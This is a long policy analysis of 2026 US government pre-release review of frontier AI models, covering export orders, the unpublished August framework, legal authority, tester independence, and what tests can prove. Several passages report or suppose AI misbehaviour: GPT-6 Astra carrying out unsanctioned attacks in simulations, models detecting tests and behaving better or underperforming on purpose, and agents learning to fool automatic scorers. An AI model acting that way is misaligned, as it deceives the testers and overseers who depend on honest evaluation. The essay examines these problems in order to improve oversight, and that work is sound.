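On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The White House had asked it to limit the release. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN story in Egypt Independent, relied on one unnamed source for its early account of the request, but OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes a company statement that it was starting with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

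Sam Altman went further in private, telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information relayed by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Approval would let officials choose OpenAI's customers, whereas OpenAI keeps that choice if it only shares its list. The evidence for approval is a leak, but Altman was well placed to know and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to his employees.

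OpenAI complied with the White House's request but objected to it. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that government vetting should not become the norm, because it keeps good tools from people who defend computer systems. According to the same story, officials reportedly considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as the Anthropic models they had just restricted.

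OpenAI had a recent example of what might follow a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios the administration had first "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave a similar account. According to the summary in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said the government asked Anthropic to fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Whether or not it was right, it received an order after refusing the request and had ninety minutes to comply.

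In July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). This is the best evidence against calling the system voluntary, because it comes from a named official who controls those tools. Kessler may have meant only to describe his legal powers, but a developer would be unwise to ignore what he said.

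Submitting to a review doesn't protect a developer from government action either. American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, and the Commerce Department shut off access anyway. With a formal licence, a developer would normally at least know that it may sell the product. Under the current arrangement, it can submit to a review and still receive a letter shutting off access three days after releasing the model.

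### Who chooses the first users

The government's role is documented for Mythos 5. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use the model, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The restriction ended four days later, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

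The evidence that this became standard practice is weaker. On 17 July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that the administration was now dictating who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says the companies would need official approval for the partner lists of their early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House replied that participation is "voluntary", which amounts to denying that it approves releases.

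CNBC's sources expected the decisions to come from Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse that officials had launched three days earlier. Quartz (2026) describes a plan for a central body with authority over who joins each rollout. Gold Eagle doesn't seem to have taken on that role. On 14 August officials reduced its role to sorting reports of software flaws and removing duplicates before they reach an existing platform, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Another office could still be vetting the partner lists, but no named official has confirmed it.

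The White House's denial may be literally true. Suppose Larkfield sends officials a list of 40 partners for Heron and they object to six. Larkfield doesn't need an official's signature to release Heron, and it is free to keep all 40 partners. It will probably drop the six because of what happened to Anthropic. The government can get most of what a licensing system would give it without having to set a standard, explain a decision or defend one in court.

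Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the right. Sacks had defended the order against Anthropic as a last resort, but after the GPT-5.6 request he warned that the country would abandon Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) called the events of June "vibe policymaking" that lacked a clear standard or predictable process.

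In May, before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, had predicted something similar. They supported the draft order because they thought that without it, officials would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case. They also conceded that helping to choose trusted partners would let officials pick winners and losers. Trump did sign an order, and the improvisation began ten days later. (Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic's staff, according to the biographies on a podcast page by Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball.)

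### The request concerning Britain

In September the administration reportedly asked developers to let American agencies test new models before the British government's AI Security Institute does. Under the request, the institute could still have tested the models afterwards. The request also fits the June order, which gives the American government access before "other trusted partners", if a foreign testing body counts as a partner.

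But if each government needs three weeks with Heron, testing in sequence takes six weeks, while testing at the same time takes three. To test in sequence, Larkfield would have to postpone the release or give the British less time. It is easy to understand why the Americans want to go first, since a model that can break into hospitals and power stations is a military asset, and no government likes an ally to learn about its companies' products first. Still, the British testers might notice a fault that the Americans miss, and that would be more useful before release.

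No statute requires a developer to put American testers first. But under the theory behind the June letter to Anthropic, letting a British official use a restricted model is an export, so Commerce could require a licence for it. A developer would have to consider that possibility before refusing to put American testers first. It is also unclear whether the August framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, one of the gaps Conner (2026) identifies in *The Many Open Questions*.

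### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. According to an earlier Fortune (2026) story, Microsoft and several smaller companies also attended. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, found that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions, so the small companies that attended seem to have been exceptions.

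Almost everything known about the contents comes from people who described the White House meetings to Axios without giving their names. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief from an advocacy group that is suing for the text, collects the details:

- The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either condition.
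- It leaves out open-source models entirely.
- During the 30-day review, the developer restricts its own employees' access to the model.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs each use.
- Officials from several parts of the administration share the review.

If these details are right, the framework goes beyond the June order in two ways. The order's threshold covers only hacking skill, while the framework's threshold, a threat to national security, could also cover help with biological weapons. The framework also restricts internal use, which the order did not. Larkfield's engineers, who had worked with Heron since 11 January, would lose some or all of their access for most of March. That would be expensive for a company that writes its software with its own models, but it would also reduce the risk of accidents like those at OpenAI, at least for that month.

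The exemption for open-source models is harder to defend on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. The exemption probably exists because officials can ask OpenAI to wait but have no comparable influence over a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights.

The administration has given little reason for keeping the text private. An unnamed official told Axios that the text being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast [it] to everyone". Officials have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but those reasons don't explain why the public can't know who conducts a review, how a company becomes a trusted partner, or what happens when a developer disagrees with the result.

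On 9 September, 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, both on the right, signed alongside Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* would accept withholding some sensitive parts, but argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it is writing rules on the same subject. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* reports that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared AI companies to banks, whose outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation.

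Protect Democracy had sued a week earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for it, according to its summary of the case. The National Cyber Director's office had replied that limited resources would keep it from answering within the usual 20 working days. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote about it.

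### Whether secrecy favours large firms

The coalition claims that sharing the framework only with the largest companies will entrench them, as does Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the rules can build the secure environment in advance, plan around the weeks when its engineers will lose access, and give customers a reliable release date. If nobody invited Larkfield to the August meeting, it might learn about the staff restriction only in February, six months after OpenAI, when it had already promised customers a product that its engineers were going to finish with Heron's help.

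Attending may also have given the companies a chance to change the rules. Fortune said the companies were reviewing a "current draft" on 4 August, although the White House had called the framework final the day before.

The claim is much less convincing for small companies in general. Most of them will never build a model that the framework covers, and the review mainly burdens the large companies that took part in the discussion. Open-source developers may even benefit, because under the reported rules they can publish immediately while OpenAI waits up to a month. They still have reason to resent being left out of the discussion.

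Developers like Larkfield, which are close to the frontier but not important enough to get an invitation, are worse off. So are companies that want early access as trusted partners. A security firm that gets Heron on 31 March has six weeks to build products with it before competitors get it on 12 May, and those competitors can't find out how to apply for early access. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that the order might create tiers of companies in this way. Keeping the criteria for partners secret does commercial harm and has no obvious security benefit, because officials could publish them without helping attackers.

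### Export controls

The government never published its June letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg did four days after Anthropic received it, which made the legal basis clearer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* and Mayer Brown both identify two grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used the second to cover every foreigner, including those working as researchers at Anthropic in California. Mayer Brown calls this use unprecedented.

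The main legal doubt is whether using a model remotely counts as exporting it. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, even in the United States, as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code. BIS concluded in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce does not already have that power.

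Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that access may eventually transfer the technology, because foreign laboratories can question a model millions of times and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the program as an export of this kind. The second reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that some individual answers might count as technology, such as working code for a cyberattack. That is more plausible, but it would justify controls on those answers, whereas the letter restricted the whole model.

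The Commerce Department also can't use this power to keep a model from American citizens, even those who might use it to do harm. The June order cut off all users only because Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that verified passports could have kept serving its American customers.

### The Defense Production Act and procurement

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president gather information from companies, and Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests. The act also mentions inspecting "property", so officials might argue that it lets them examine a model. They would have to connect the inspection to the country's capacity to supply its defense, which is easy for a model the Pentagon uses and harder for a chatbot.

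The second is to put the government's orders ahead of other customers'. This is the power Hegseth threatened to use on Anthropic in February. It suits a factory with a limited number of turbines better than a company whose model can serve many customers at once. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a company to make a version it doesn't sell. It is also a poor way to delay a release, because the act forbids using it to control a product's general distribution unless the president finds that the product is scarce, is essential to national defense, and can't otherwise be secured without serious disruption.

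Procurement is the simplest source of influence, because the government can refuse to buy any model that its testers haven't examined. A developer can avoid this condition by giving up federal business. The law also limits which conditions the president can attach to federal contracts. In 2022 an appeals court held that the purchasing statute probably did not let Biden require contractors to have their employees vaccinated. A testing condition should be easier to defend, because testing a product that the government is buying is much more closely related to purchasing.

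| Power | Could it force a developer to submit to testing? | Could it delay a release? | Use against AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Indirectly, as a condition of a licence | To foreigners, if using a model is an export | The June 2026 order against Anthropic |
| Defense Production Act: information | Perhaps, through the power to inspect property | No | Biden's reporting rule, which Trump revoked |
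| Defense Production Act: priority orders | No | Very doubtful | Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February |
| Procurement | Yes, for companies that want federal contracts | Only by making federal contracts depend on it | "Any lawful use" terms and the exclusion of Anthropic |

None of these powers was written for testing AI models, and only export controls have delayed a model. The government hasn't publicly invoked any statute for the GPT-5.6 request or the August framework. It may think it doesn't need one if the companies agree.

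### When every company says it agreed

The main check on federal agencies is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets people harmed by an agency ask a court to cancel decisions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's powers, or skip required steps such as public comment. But it covers only final decisions with legal consequences, and a request has none on its face. Courts sometimes consider how an agency uses a document as well as what the agency calls it. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit threw out air pollution guidance that was labeled non-binding because the Environmental Protection Agency was treating it as binding. A challenger to the August framework would want to cite that case, but would first need to obtain a copy of the framework.

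The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court can't overturn an export order merely because it is unreasonable. In a 2022 case brought by a Chinese textile company over its place on a trade blacklist, the D.C. Circuit held that a challenger must show that Commerce clearly and obviously exceeded its authority under the statute. Challengers can also bring constitutional claims. The theory that remote use is an export may be wrong, but under the 2022 standard a court could overturn an order based on it only if the error were obvious.

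A court challenge also needs someone willing to sue. OpenAI is the obvious candidate over GPT-5.6, but it says it agreed, and it needs officials' goodwill for its next model. Customers have less to lose. Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. A week later Commerce lifted the controls and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether the order was lawful.

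Export cases often end after the government lifts the restriction being challenged. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit dismissed an appeal over export licences after the State Department dropped its policy of refusing them. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (Western District of Texas, 2023), the government argued that a dispute over files for 3-D printed guns had ended because it no longer regulated their export. Legion could have continued its case. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the no-fly list after the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back. But a small company has little reason to pay for a test case once it has its model back.

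The First Amendment offers another way to challenge government pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its views on guns, and offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing or suppressing someone else's speech. To distinguish the two, judges consider the official's words, the official's power over the company, and whether the company reasonably took the message as a threat.

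On those tests, the GPT-5.6 request looks fairly coercive. Commerce had just shut off a competitor's models, and OpenAI said openly that it disliked the restriction. But the regulator in *Vullo* allegedly objected to the NRA's opinions, whereas officials restricted GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities, so the case applies only if releasing a model counts as speech. *Vullo* would help a developer far more if officials had threatened the company for criticizing them, which is close to what Judge Lin found in the supply-chain case.

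Any plaintiff other than the developer would also have to show that the government caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts, and lost because the platforms had often acted on their own judgment. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 has a better case, since OpenAI publicly attributed the limited release to a government request. If OpenAI had said only that it was being careful, the customer probably could not show that the government was responsible. Agreement between companies and officials therefore protects the arrangement from court review almost as well as a statute would.

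### Whether an AI model is speech

A statute requiring tests would remove the doubts about the government's authority to require them, leaving only constitutional objections. A developer challenging a licensing law like the MONITOR Act would probably first argue that it is a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before anyone has heard it. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional.

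Developers have some good precedents for challenging a requirement that the government approve models before release. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year earlier, another appeals court had ruled that export licensing of encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. Models also produce essays, advice and jokes, and people have a right to receive information as well as to express it. On this view, requiring approval before a model's release resembles a prior restraint on speech and on access to information.

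The government would reply that it is regulating what the model does, such as when Heron logs in to a water utility and changes a pump's settings, rather than what it says. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that code can be speech and still perform a function that the law may restrict. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. No Supreme Court decision settles the question for AI models.

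Both sides are partly right, because one model can do all these things. It is sensible to look at what a law restricts. Requiring approval before Heron may give political advice would be censorship, while requiring someone to test Heron before it may operate other people's computers restricts conduct. Publishing weights is harder to classify, because the same file is both a scientific publication and a working tool.

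Procedure would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to justify a ban, and bore the burden of proof there. Later decisions relax these requirements for permit systems that ignore the content of speech, but still require clear standards so that officials can't favour their friends. The emergency orders in the July version of the FRONTIER Act come fairly close to the *Freedman* requirements, with fixed time limits and a hearing where the secretary must justify the order. A law that banned release until officials approved, with no deadline for them to decide, would be much harder to defend. SAFE's rule on internal use should be easier to defend on speech grounds, because a company that runs a model privately isn't publishing anything.

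The government can lose in court even when it cites national security. The Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers in 1971 despite warnings of serious harm. But in 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing details of how a hydrogen bomb works. That case ended without an appeals ruling after others published similar material. A model that could design such a weapon would give the government a stronger case than most classified documents do.

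### Inspections and trade secrets

SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which raises a question under the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. Officials generally need a warrant to inspect a business. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining, and running car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had regulated them for centuries. Frontier AI has hardly any history of regulation, so developers have the better argument on whether the exception applies to them.

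Supporters of SAFE can point out that the exception depends partly on danger. The government has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the 1970s, and AI companies that warn of catastrophe can't easily claim that their industry is as harmless as the hotel business. Congress could also avoid most of the problem by letting a developer challenge an inspection before a neutral judge and punishing refusal only after the judge has ruled. Or it could require inspectors to get administrative warrants, which take only a reasonable plan for choosing whom to inspect, not evidence that the company did anything wrong. The Fourth Amendment would therefore affect how Congress wrote the law more than whether it could write one. A law that let evaluators test Heron on a schedule would be fairly safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge, unlike one that let them read Larkfield's emails whenever they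 liked.

The government might have to pay AI developers for trade secrets it requires them to hand over. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that secret test data on pesticides was property, and that the government had to pay if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. It owed nothing for data the company submitted knowing that disclosure was possible, because the company got permission to sell its pesticide in return. Congress could try the same bargain with AI developers, giving them permission to sell a model in return for their data. Developers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins in which the Court said that selling an ordinary product is not a special government benefit. That argument would be weaker for more dangerous models, because they are more like pesticides.

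In either case the usual remedy is compensation, so a developer normally can't stop a test by pointing to its secrets, but it can insist that they be protected. It is already a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets, but that law generally doesn't cover the staff of private verification organizations, which both MONITOR and FRONTIER would use. If one of those testers took Heron's training methods to a competitor, Larkfield could sue the tester, but it would be unlikely to recover much of the $3 billion it had spent on AI. Either bill would need its own penalties for leaks and rules on where testers may work next.

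## Who should test models, when, and what tests can show

A law that protects Larkfield's secrets from leaks must also specify who may see them. SAFE would have government staff test models, MONITOR and FRONTIER would use independent verification organizations, and the September accord relies on auditors hired by the companies. These testers differ in what they know, what they have clearance to see, and what they risk by reporting bad news. All of them can establish far more about a model's capabilities than about how it will behave once it is in use.

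### Three kinds of tester

| | Government staff | Independent verification organization | Auditor hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Access to intelligence and weapons specialists, but limited by federal pay | Can pay market salaries, but the field is young | Varies with what the developer wants to buy |
| Security clearance | Routine | Needs a federal sponsor | Needs a federal sponsor |
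| Who pays | Taxpayers | The developer, in the July FRONTIER bill | The developer |
| Main conflict of interest | Pressure from politicians | Wants repeat business, but needs its licence | Wants repeat business |
| What it may publish | What its superiors allow | What the law requires or permits | What the contract permits |

The NSA's hacking benchmark is classified, so an auditor without a security clearance can't run it or find out how close Heron is to the threshold. A private body can employ cleared staff, but a federal agency has to sponsor them and the vetting is slow. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months.

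The government has more trouble competing on pay. IFP, a think tank, budgets a salary of $195,200 for each technical specialist at CAISI and says senior researchers would cost more. AI companies often pay them several times as much. Some take government jobs anyway. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

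Private testers can do excellent technical work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skill, reports that the model solved 39 percent of the firm's hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category. But reporting that a new model is much stronger than the last one does its developer little commercial harm, and a firm would need more courage to publish that a client's safeguards don't work.

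Inspectors can be less honest when the companies they inspect pay them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For a random group of factories, they assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

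The remedy would transfer quite easily to AI testing, although judging a model is harder than measuring smoke. Developers could pay into a fund, and CAISI could assign the testers. H.R. 9925 would instead have very large developers hire their own verification organization, so the bill's main protection against lenient testing is the government's control over licences.

Government testers don't depend on developers for fees, but they work for politicians. An administration that has praised the industry's self-policing may not welcome a finding that a leading model is dangerous. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. Part of its job is breaking into foreign networks, so it may prefer to use a new capability quietly.

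### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI is the obvious government body to test models, but it is small and has had a turbulent year. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
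|---|---|---|
| Staff | Probably about 30 | About 100 in May 2026 |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million in fiscal 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Head | Acting director since July | Chief executive, Henry de Zoete |
| Published test results | Stopped in June | Continue |
| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

The British staff figure comes from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Two other entries are estimates. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, while ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The funding ratios agree fairly well once the loan is allowed for, since Transformer counts it and ABC News doesn't. IFP's figures also support the staff estimate. IFP puts the full cost of a specialist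 at about $350,000, so $10 million would pay for 28 people if none of it went to computers.

CAISI may get more money, but there is no agreement on how much it needs. IFP estimates $26 million a year for a basic version and $84 million for one that could do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed raising that to $100 million and removing a cap on technical experts, but withdrew both amendments because the right numbers weren't yet clear. This bill also lapses on 3 January.

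Funding alone wouldn't make officials heed CAISI's test results. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before Commerce shut off access in June, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. The center has also struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been filling in (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

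In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story in The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump might bring it prominence and money. Both could be right, but because CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, outsiders have no good way to tell whether anyone has softened them.

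Britain's AI Security Institute has no power over developers either, so its better record has other causes. Transformer points out that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and credit CAISI with none. The institute also publishes results that are unfavorable to developers. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Six weeks later OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra to test. This is only one case, but it suggests that a government tester can be candid without losing access.

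### What a tester needs from the developer

To measure how skilled a model is, testers need a version with its safeguards removed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for prohibited hacking help in a set of tests that used jailbreaks. At that rate, a tester who made 200 requests would get about 17 answers, too few to judge the model's skill. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how well the safeguards hold. In May, The Star reported that British testers had gotten hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

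They also need the model's internal reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. Developers often show customers only a summary. Suppose Heron fails to break into a test network. The full text might show that it lacked the skill, that it misread the instructions, or that a server in the test had crashed. Only a lack of skill would be reassuring. Reading the full text is slow work. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages to check whether a model really solved a problem or failed only because the question was flawed.

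Training records help testers interpret a score. If Larkfield trained Heron on an old set of hacking exercises and the testers use the same set, Heron may do well from memory. The records also show what Larkfield rewarded. A model that earned rewards for satisfying an automatic scorer may have learned to fool scorers, which is roughly what METR thinks OpenAI's agents were attempting in July. But these records are among the secrets developers guard most closely, and a voluntary scheme is least likely to obtain them.

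Finally, testers need enough time, or they will tend to underestimate what a model can do. A model's performance depends on the tools and instructions it is given, and IFP says that finding its highest capabilities takes experimentation.

### The British test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December the British institute published a test that shows what a well-funded government tester can do. It had spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders of the institute's earlier networks had planted a weakness for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so a model had to find a way in that the network's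 designers didn't know about.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped during the runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's own view that both models had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking skill on the company's scale. OpenAI uses that level for models that can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Outside confirmation is valuable because a developer has a commercial reason to rate its own model too low. The test also compared the models fairly, since all three were tested on the same network.

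The test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main caveats: the safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also states that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

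The missing security team probably matters most for judging the danger to real companies. An alert team might notice an intruder well within 15 hours, although many companies have no such team. The setup error makes the network look somewhat less secure than the institute intended. It matters less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if the older model had the same head start. The missing safeguards don't weaken the finding about skill, but they limit what it implies about the public version. Twelve successes in twelve runs on Zero Energy are statistically consistent with any true success rate above about 78 percent on that one network, and they are weak evidence about a network with a different design.

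The test also shows how quickly a benchmark can become too easy. The AI Security Institute reported that in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's older simulations, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By November, two models were succeeding in every completed run of a much harder simulation. De Zoete wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". When a model always succeeds, testers can measure only its speed and cost. A harder network may take another five months to build.

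### What 30 days allows

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. At the median cost per run, the 12 runs cost about $2,000. Most of the expense comes earlier, when people design the tests. The 30-day period in the June order would allow several tests of this length, but its usefulness depends on the tests officials have ready when it starts.

An unexpected finding takes up much more of the period. A month is long enough to examine a model thoroughly once, but a second examination after retraining would be hurried. In the Heron story, testers found the danger to water utilities on 15 March, with 16 days left. If Larkfield retrained the model and delivered a new version on 26 March, the testers would have five days to examine it, and the retraining might have changed other behaviour as well.

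Two or three developers might also submit models in the same month. If CAISI split its 30 people evenly among three models, each would get ten, including managers. Adding staff would probably help more than returning to the 90-day period in Trump's abandoned draft, because the same few people would still have little time for new tests. Continued access after release would also help, since testers could follow up on problems that customers report. The June order doesn't forbid this, but Larkfield would have to agree.

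Early testing is useful only if people act on the results. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after the British tests, and the institute published its results roughly two weeks after the launch. Until then, companies deciding whether to improve their defenses had to rely on OpenAI's own rating.

### What a pass proves

Testers who see a model break into a network know that it can, but they learn much less when it fails or behaves well. Suppose Heron completes 1,000 test tasks without exceeding its instructions. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is consistent with misbehaviour in up to about 3 of every 1,000 tasks. If customers gave Heron a million tasks a day, it could misbehave about 3,000 times a day at that rate.

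Running more tests would narrow that range, but only if Heron behaved the same in tests as in ordinary use. Models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested. A model that behaves better when it detects these signs will do so in all 1,000 runs, and another 100,000 would repeat the same error. It might also underperform on a test of dangerous skills and so appear harmless.

A pass-or-fail rule should therefore give more weight to a fail than to a pass. A fail on a well-designed test is a good reason to stop a release, but a pass is better treated as permission to continue carefully, perhaps by releasing the model to a few customers at first and monitoring what it does. A licensing law that attached great weight to a single pass would also encourage developers to train models specifically to pass that test.

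However, a law with no pass mark would leave developers unsure what standard they must meet and give officials wide discretion. Tests measure dangerous capabilities fairly well but behaviour badly, so the sensible compromise is to set firm limits for those capabilities and rely more on continuing supervision for behaviour. Even the capability limits would need frequent revision, as Zero Energy shows.

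### Access that depends on consent

METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models since 2025, with the company's permission. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. Reviews that depend on a company's consent can still be critical. Anthropic continued to cooperate, and in May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that part of a later Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about risk.

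The most important of these reviews came on 5 November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build rather than those it had observed.

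Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since details of how AI accelerates research at one company might help its rivals do the same. But the redactions are also convenient for Anthropic, because they prevent other researchers from checking a conclusion that affects the company's reputation and value. Readers have to trust METR, which receives access and free computing from the companies it studies.

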